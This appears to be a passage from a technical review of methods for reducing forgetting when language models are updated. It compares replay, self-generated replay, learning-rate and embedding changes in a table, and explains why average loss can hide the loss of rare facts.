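In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe replay as the most direct way to reduce forgetting but say it needs a lot of storage. Using self-generated text avoids storing old data, but the developer has to generate the text and, for the KL penalty, also run a frozen copy of the old model. The table compares the remedies from the main trials.

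| Remedy | Old data needed? | Main cost | Measures of what the model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored text (Ibrahim and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | Yes | Less room for new text, or more training | Loss, benchmarks, proper nouns in Wikipedia |
| Self-generated replay (Marek and colleagues) | No | Generating text and training on it | Loss, accuracy on simple tasks, three benchmarks |
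| Lower learning rate during the update (Rofin and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | No | More steps, or less learning | Loss, benchmarks, proper nouns in Wikipedia |
| Earlier placement (Feng and colleagues) | No, but the later data must be available before pre-training | Planning, and a new pre-training run if the model already exists | Loss on web text, music and instructions |
| Higher ε for output embeddings (Han and colleagues) | No | Almost none | Mainly loss on English, code and mathematics |

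The percentages from different trials don't show which remedy works best. Han and colleagues' 68% and the 31% from sharpness-aware training, for instance, come from trials that differed in their models, new data and measures of forgetting.

None of these trials tracked individual facts grouped by how often they had appeared in the old data. Benchmarks mostly test widely known facts and reasoning, and a model can lose facts with little change in its average loss, as Liao and colleagues' tests on names showed. Suppose one token in 10,000 completes a rare fact, and the loss on each of those tokens rises by 3 nats, which makes the correct token about twenty times less likely. The average loss then rises by only 0.0003 nats, far less than the differences between methods in Li and colleagues' results.

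Li and colleagues' test on proper nouns avoids part of this problem, but it still averages over famous and obscure subjects. They also wrote fill-in-the-blank questions about facts from Wikidata, but relied on perplexity instead because their models answered so few correctly that the results were mostly noise.
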